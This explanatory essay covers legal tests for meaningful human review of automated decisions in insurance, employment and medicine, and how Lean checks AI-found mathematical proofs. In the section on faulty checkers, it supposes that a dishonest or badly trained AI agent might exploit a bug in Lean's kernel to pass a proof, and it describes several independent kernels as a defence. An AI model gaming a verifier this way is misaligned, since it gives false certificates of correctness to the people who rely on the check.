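The federal government has adopted a similar rule for its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can help to approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse one.

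Requiring a person only for refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. But the government pays the companies that employ the clinicians a share of the money their reviews save, so the companies earn more when more refusals stand. Requiring the clinicians to be licensed does not remove that incentive, though the government also adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and doctors can resubmit refused requests, which should discourage careless denials.

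### What each legal test requires

Under guidelines on Article 22 that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

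The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, set a higher standard in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so a company doesn't break the law merely by falling short of these definitions.

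The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, enough information, real freedom to override the system, and the intention to protect the people affected. It adds that reviewers need enough time. One of its examples is a system Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could move a job seeker to a different group, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS says that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

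Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty for human oversight on the developer. A high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

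Developers may struggle to give overseers the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's language model. The seller may not know enough about the model to document it properly, which may leave the employer unable to oversee the software well.

California's privacy regulations also define human involvement. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about loans and jobs, will have to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

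The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a different test to software that advises doctors. Under a 2016 law, such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, since revised, the FDA also excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because people are more prone to automation bias when they have no time to consider other information.

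The table compares what each test requires a company to show about the reviewer.

| Test | Competence | Information | Time | Authority | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Yes | All relevant data | Not specified | Yes | Some actual influence |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | Yes | Enough to evaluate the decision | Enough for the task | Yes, without fear of consequences | Better outcomes |
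| AI Act | Yes, with training | The system's limits and how to read its output | Not specified | Yes | Not required |
| California privacy rules | Able to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | Yes | Not required |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | The patient's history and circumstances, and the treating doctor's advice | Not specified | Yes, for every denial | Not required |
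| FDA condition | Assumes a health professional | The basis for the recommendation | Excluded urgent decisions in 2022 | Assumed | Not required |

Under the GDPR, the California privacy rules and the FDA's condition, a company can avoid some or all of the regulation by showing that a person really decides. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate the person's role. The AI Act creates less of this incentive, because a high-risk system normally remains subject to the Act's other requirements even when a person oversees it.

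### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that many rules requiring human oversight of algorithms make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the promise of oversight then makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to the staff who operate them. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start using it.

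In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona fits this description. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators criticised the driver, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver failed at the job, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and people are bad at staying attentive in that role.

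The insurance cases have gone differently so far. ProPublica named some of the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, but the patients are suing the company. Their claims depend on promises and laws saying that a clinician would decide. Without such promises, UnitedHealth's customers would have lost the contract claims that are now forcing the company to disclose how it used nH Predict. Defenders of oversight rules can therefore answer Green that requiring human judgement sometimes exposes a flawed system instead of legitimising it.

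Green's claim about human ability is also too broad if it means that reviewers catch almost no errors. In the mammogram experiments, radiologists corrected between a fifth and nearly half of the wrong suggestions, though they wrongly changed some correct ones.

Another defence is that people deserve a hearing even if it does not make decisions more accurate on average. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An appeal can also bring in facts that the machine lacked, as van Terheyden's did. But appeals help only those who complain, and a company can offer them without pretending that a person considered the original decision. It could openly call its first decision automated, test the system to that standard and pay for a proper appeal. European certificates take a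 similar approach by allowing ChestLink to report normal chest X-rays, and Vara's software to report clearly normal mammograms, without a radiologist, so nobody has to sign those reports for appearance's sake.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that allow for this. Laux's six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, are that organisations should justify their use of the system, rotate overseers, have more than one person or body make decisions, limit each overseer's powers, let people challenge the oversight in court, and publish how it works, including the results of any performance tests.

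This answers much of Green's criticism. Both proposals require evidence that the oversight works, and neither depends on one conscientious employee. The EDPS gives a reason not to depend on one. In an experiment, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

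Some of Laux's measures have drawbacks, though. Rotating overseers makes it harder for them to become too close to a company, but also removes people who have learned how its system fails. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same recommendation and defer to it. The EDPS describes an alternative in which two people judge a case without knowing each other's answers, as European radiologists do with mammograms. Reviewing a claim for a $350 blood test this way might cost more than paying it.

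### What a narrating reviewer could still pass

Suppose an insurer employs a licensed doctor who is trained on its software. The doctor has every patient's full record on screen, five minutes for each case, and written authority to overrule any recommendation. The doctor opens each file, waits, and signs whatever the software recommends.

This arrangement would probably satisfy the AI Act's requirements for the reviewer, because the doctor has the competence, training and authority to intervene. California's privacy rules and SB 1120 both require the doctor to consider the information, so narrating violates them. The arrangement could still appear to comply, because a regulator checking the access logs would see that a trained person had opened the right records. The FDA's condition concerns the software's design and intended use, so the doctor's behaviour would hardly affect whether the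 software meets it.

The GDPR guidelines are harder to satisfy because the doctor has no actual influence on the results. But the insurer could reply that the doctor agreed every time because the software was right every time. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the lung scans, the percentage alone can't show whether the officers deferred too readily.

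Review time is limited as evidence in the same way. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that reviewers did not read the patients' records, but an average of five minutes does not show that they thought about them. A minimum time set by regulators would rule out the fastest rubber-stamping, but some companies would respond by making their reviewers wait before signing.

The EDPS's own definitions require better decisions, so they would exclude this doctor. The paper also suggests ways to collect the evidence. A company can record the reviewer's decision before revealing the machine's, or copy a method from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

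An insurer could do the same by taking 20 old claims that independent doctors have agreed it should pay, marking each for denial, and mixing them with claims it should refuse. A doctor who caught 14% of wrong denials would miss all 20 only about one time in 20, so a doctor who signs all 20 almost certainly catches very few. The claims the insurer should refuse would show whether a doctor who catches the errors is just approving every claim. None of the binding rules in the table requires a company to run such a test.

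## Computer-checked mathematical proofs: what is left for people to check

An insurer may have to plant errors to find out whether its doctors read the claims they sign. Mathematicians can instead have a computer check every step of a proof, provided someone writes the proof in a strict enough language. This is possible because each step either follows from earlier steps or doesn't. People can then spend their time on the questions a computer can't settle.

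### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which first appeared in 2013, is a programming language for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. In a set of MIT lecture notes titled *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes the language's central idea as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources.

Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. To prove that 7 is odd, someone applies this theorem to a proof that 7 is prime and a proof that 7 is greater than 2. The kernel checks that these are the two facts the theorem requires, and that the result is the statement the person set out to prove. If the person supplied a proof that 11 is prime instead of a proof that 7 is prime, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof is a very large number of steps like this, going back to definitions and a few basic assumptions called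 axioms. The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they understood it.

Computer checking can help even when a person wrote the proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

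### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every point where this function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper.

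The code ran to 17 million lines. Someone who read ten lines a minute for eight hours every day would need almost ten years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks a day later.

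None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, but people still had to make sure the computer had checked the right thing.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an invented attempt to state and prove it in Lean.

```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : Even n) :
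    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n :=
  ⟨1, 1, fun h => absurd h.1 Nat.not_prime_one⟩
```

The second line of the theorem should require two numbers, *p* and *q*, that are both prime *and* add up to *n*. Because of the arrow, it only requires two numbers that add up to *n* *if* they are both prime. The last line sets both numbers to 1. Since 1 is not prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The proof is valid, but it proves nothing about sums of primes. Changing the arrow to ∧, the symbol for "and", would give the real conjecture, and this one-line proof would no longer work.

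Trying to prove a misstated theorem can reveal the mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and nobody could complete a proof of it. A finished proof therefore shows that the statement is not accidentally false, but the statement may still be easier to prove than the intended theorem.

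For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved it exactly as written. A number theorist could therefore check one short statement and the definition of the zeta function instead of 17 million lines of code.

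Other theorems are much harder to state. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it. The Xena post counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, many of them outside Mathlib, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable up to a point, because a definition that left out a real group would usually make the theorem false. But a definition that was too loose could let in extra groups and leave a true but weaker theorem, much like the Goldbach example.

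Sometimes the Lean code that accompanies a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code omits the main theorem in about 38 of these cases. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that it did.

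Researchers differ in how much of this checking they do themselves. For *Competitive Random-Order Correlation k-Clustering* (2026), the researchers checked every definition and theorem statement in the code by hand, and did so again after Claude updated it. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) warns readers that its AI-written definitions could contain errors, even though its author inspected them. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), Claude wrote the Lean code and OpenAI's Codex checked that its statements matched the text. A second company's model may well catch the first one's mistakes, but both could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A person who passes on Codex's verdict without reading the statements is only repeating it, even though the proof itself is sound.

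### Extra assumptions and faulty checkers

A computer-checked proof can also be misleading because it assumes too much. Lean lets users add their own axioms, which could even include the theorem itself, and a placeholder called "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, and warned of contradictory assumptions placed just before a theorem. For example, anything follows from the assumption that *n* is both even and odd. Lean can list the axioms behind a result, and for the Riemann hypothesis it listed only the three standard ones. Contradictory conditions inside a theorem won't appear on that list, so someone has to read the statement to find them.

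The certificate may also leave out part of the claim. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (2026), a paper about faster algorithms, has most of its mathematics in Lean but not its running times, so Lean does not check that the algorithms are faster. The researchers listed these omissions. Formalising the rest still exposed three errors in a draft, including one involving a factor of 2.

That leaves the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents have become very good at finding them. A dishonest or badly trained agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent try this without being told to, but the number of bugs people found did spike briefly in 2026.

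The usual protection is to run several kernels by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a kernel called con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it is slightly circular because the official Lean kernel checked it. A translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, guards against faults in Lean's compiler. The communities ran both versions on the Riemann proof, along with the official kernel and several others. It is far less likely that all of these kernels would accept a false step than that a tired referee would miss a gap.

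### Explaining a proof that is already certified

A certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show why, or what else the method could do. After OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said the proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

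Hexagon, a site for preprints, labels papers by how far people understand them. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which describes another AI result formalised in Lean, carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". This label is more informative than a signature, which implies that someone has followed the whole argument.

People who work to understand a result can also improve it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a way to lower it while working on a related problem in cryptography, in a session with no human input, and the company shared the model's algorithm with two specialists. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026)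 presents a version that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. This refutes the assumption, although it saves less than 2% even for a billion numbers, if everything else is equal.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote the algorithm in clearer language. They also left out one of the model's constructions because published results already did the job and showed more plainly how the problem connects to others. They made one of those published results work without random choices. They then developed a version that answers questions not given in advance, and used it to disprove parts of three other conjectures. After they had finished writing, Anthropic had a model certify the main theorems in Lean. The list of certified theorems does not include the disproofs, so readers rely on the authors' own checking for those.

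The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that if a simple enough formula with many yes-or-no inputs gives varying answers, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on them. It implies that quantum computers cannot have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof that the startup's research system had found using an Anthropic model. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised this certified proof into four main steps and related each to earlier research. They proved a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas easier to see.

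In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. These reasons support each other because Lean's kernel is better at finding a faulty step on page 40 of a long proof, while an expert who follows the argument would notice if a proof about primes never used the fact that a number was prime.

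Explaining differs from narrating because the explainer can find a gap, a shorter route or a stronger result. But people can delegate explanation too. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions that Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Someone who published such a text unread would be narrating, however clear it was. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, at least lists what remains to be written up. Its 265 pages reduce the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation of why.

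### Why a mammogram has no such check

Lean can check a proof because the theorem has an exact statement. Stating formally that a mammogram shows cancer would require defining what cancer looks like in terms of the brightness of each pixel, which nobody can do. A computer could prove that the software gave an image a score above 0.9, but as with the Goldbach theorem above, this would be a correct proof of the wrong statement, because the patient wants to know whether they have cancer.

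Even with a perfect definition, the evidence may be incomplete. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but two women can have almost identical mammograms when only one has cancer. Biopsy and follow-up are slow checks that work by getting new evidence from the patient. A radiologist's check is also not much easier than the original task, because confirming that a mammogram is clear means searching the whole image again. Lean's kernel, by contrast, can check a proof far more easily than anyone can find one.

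Formal proof could still help with the parts of medicine that people have turned into rules. A computer could prove that a hospital's software calculates the Glasgow-Blatchford score correctly for every possible input. Someone would still have to check that the blood pressure in the record belonged to the right patient.
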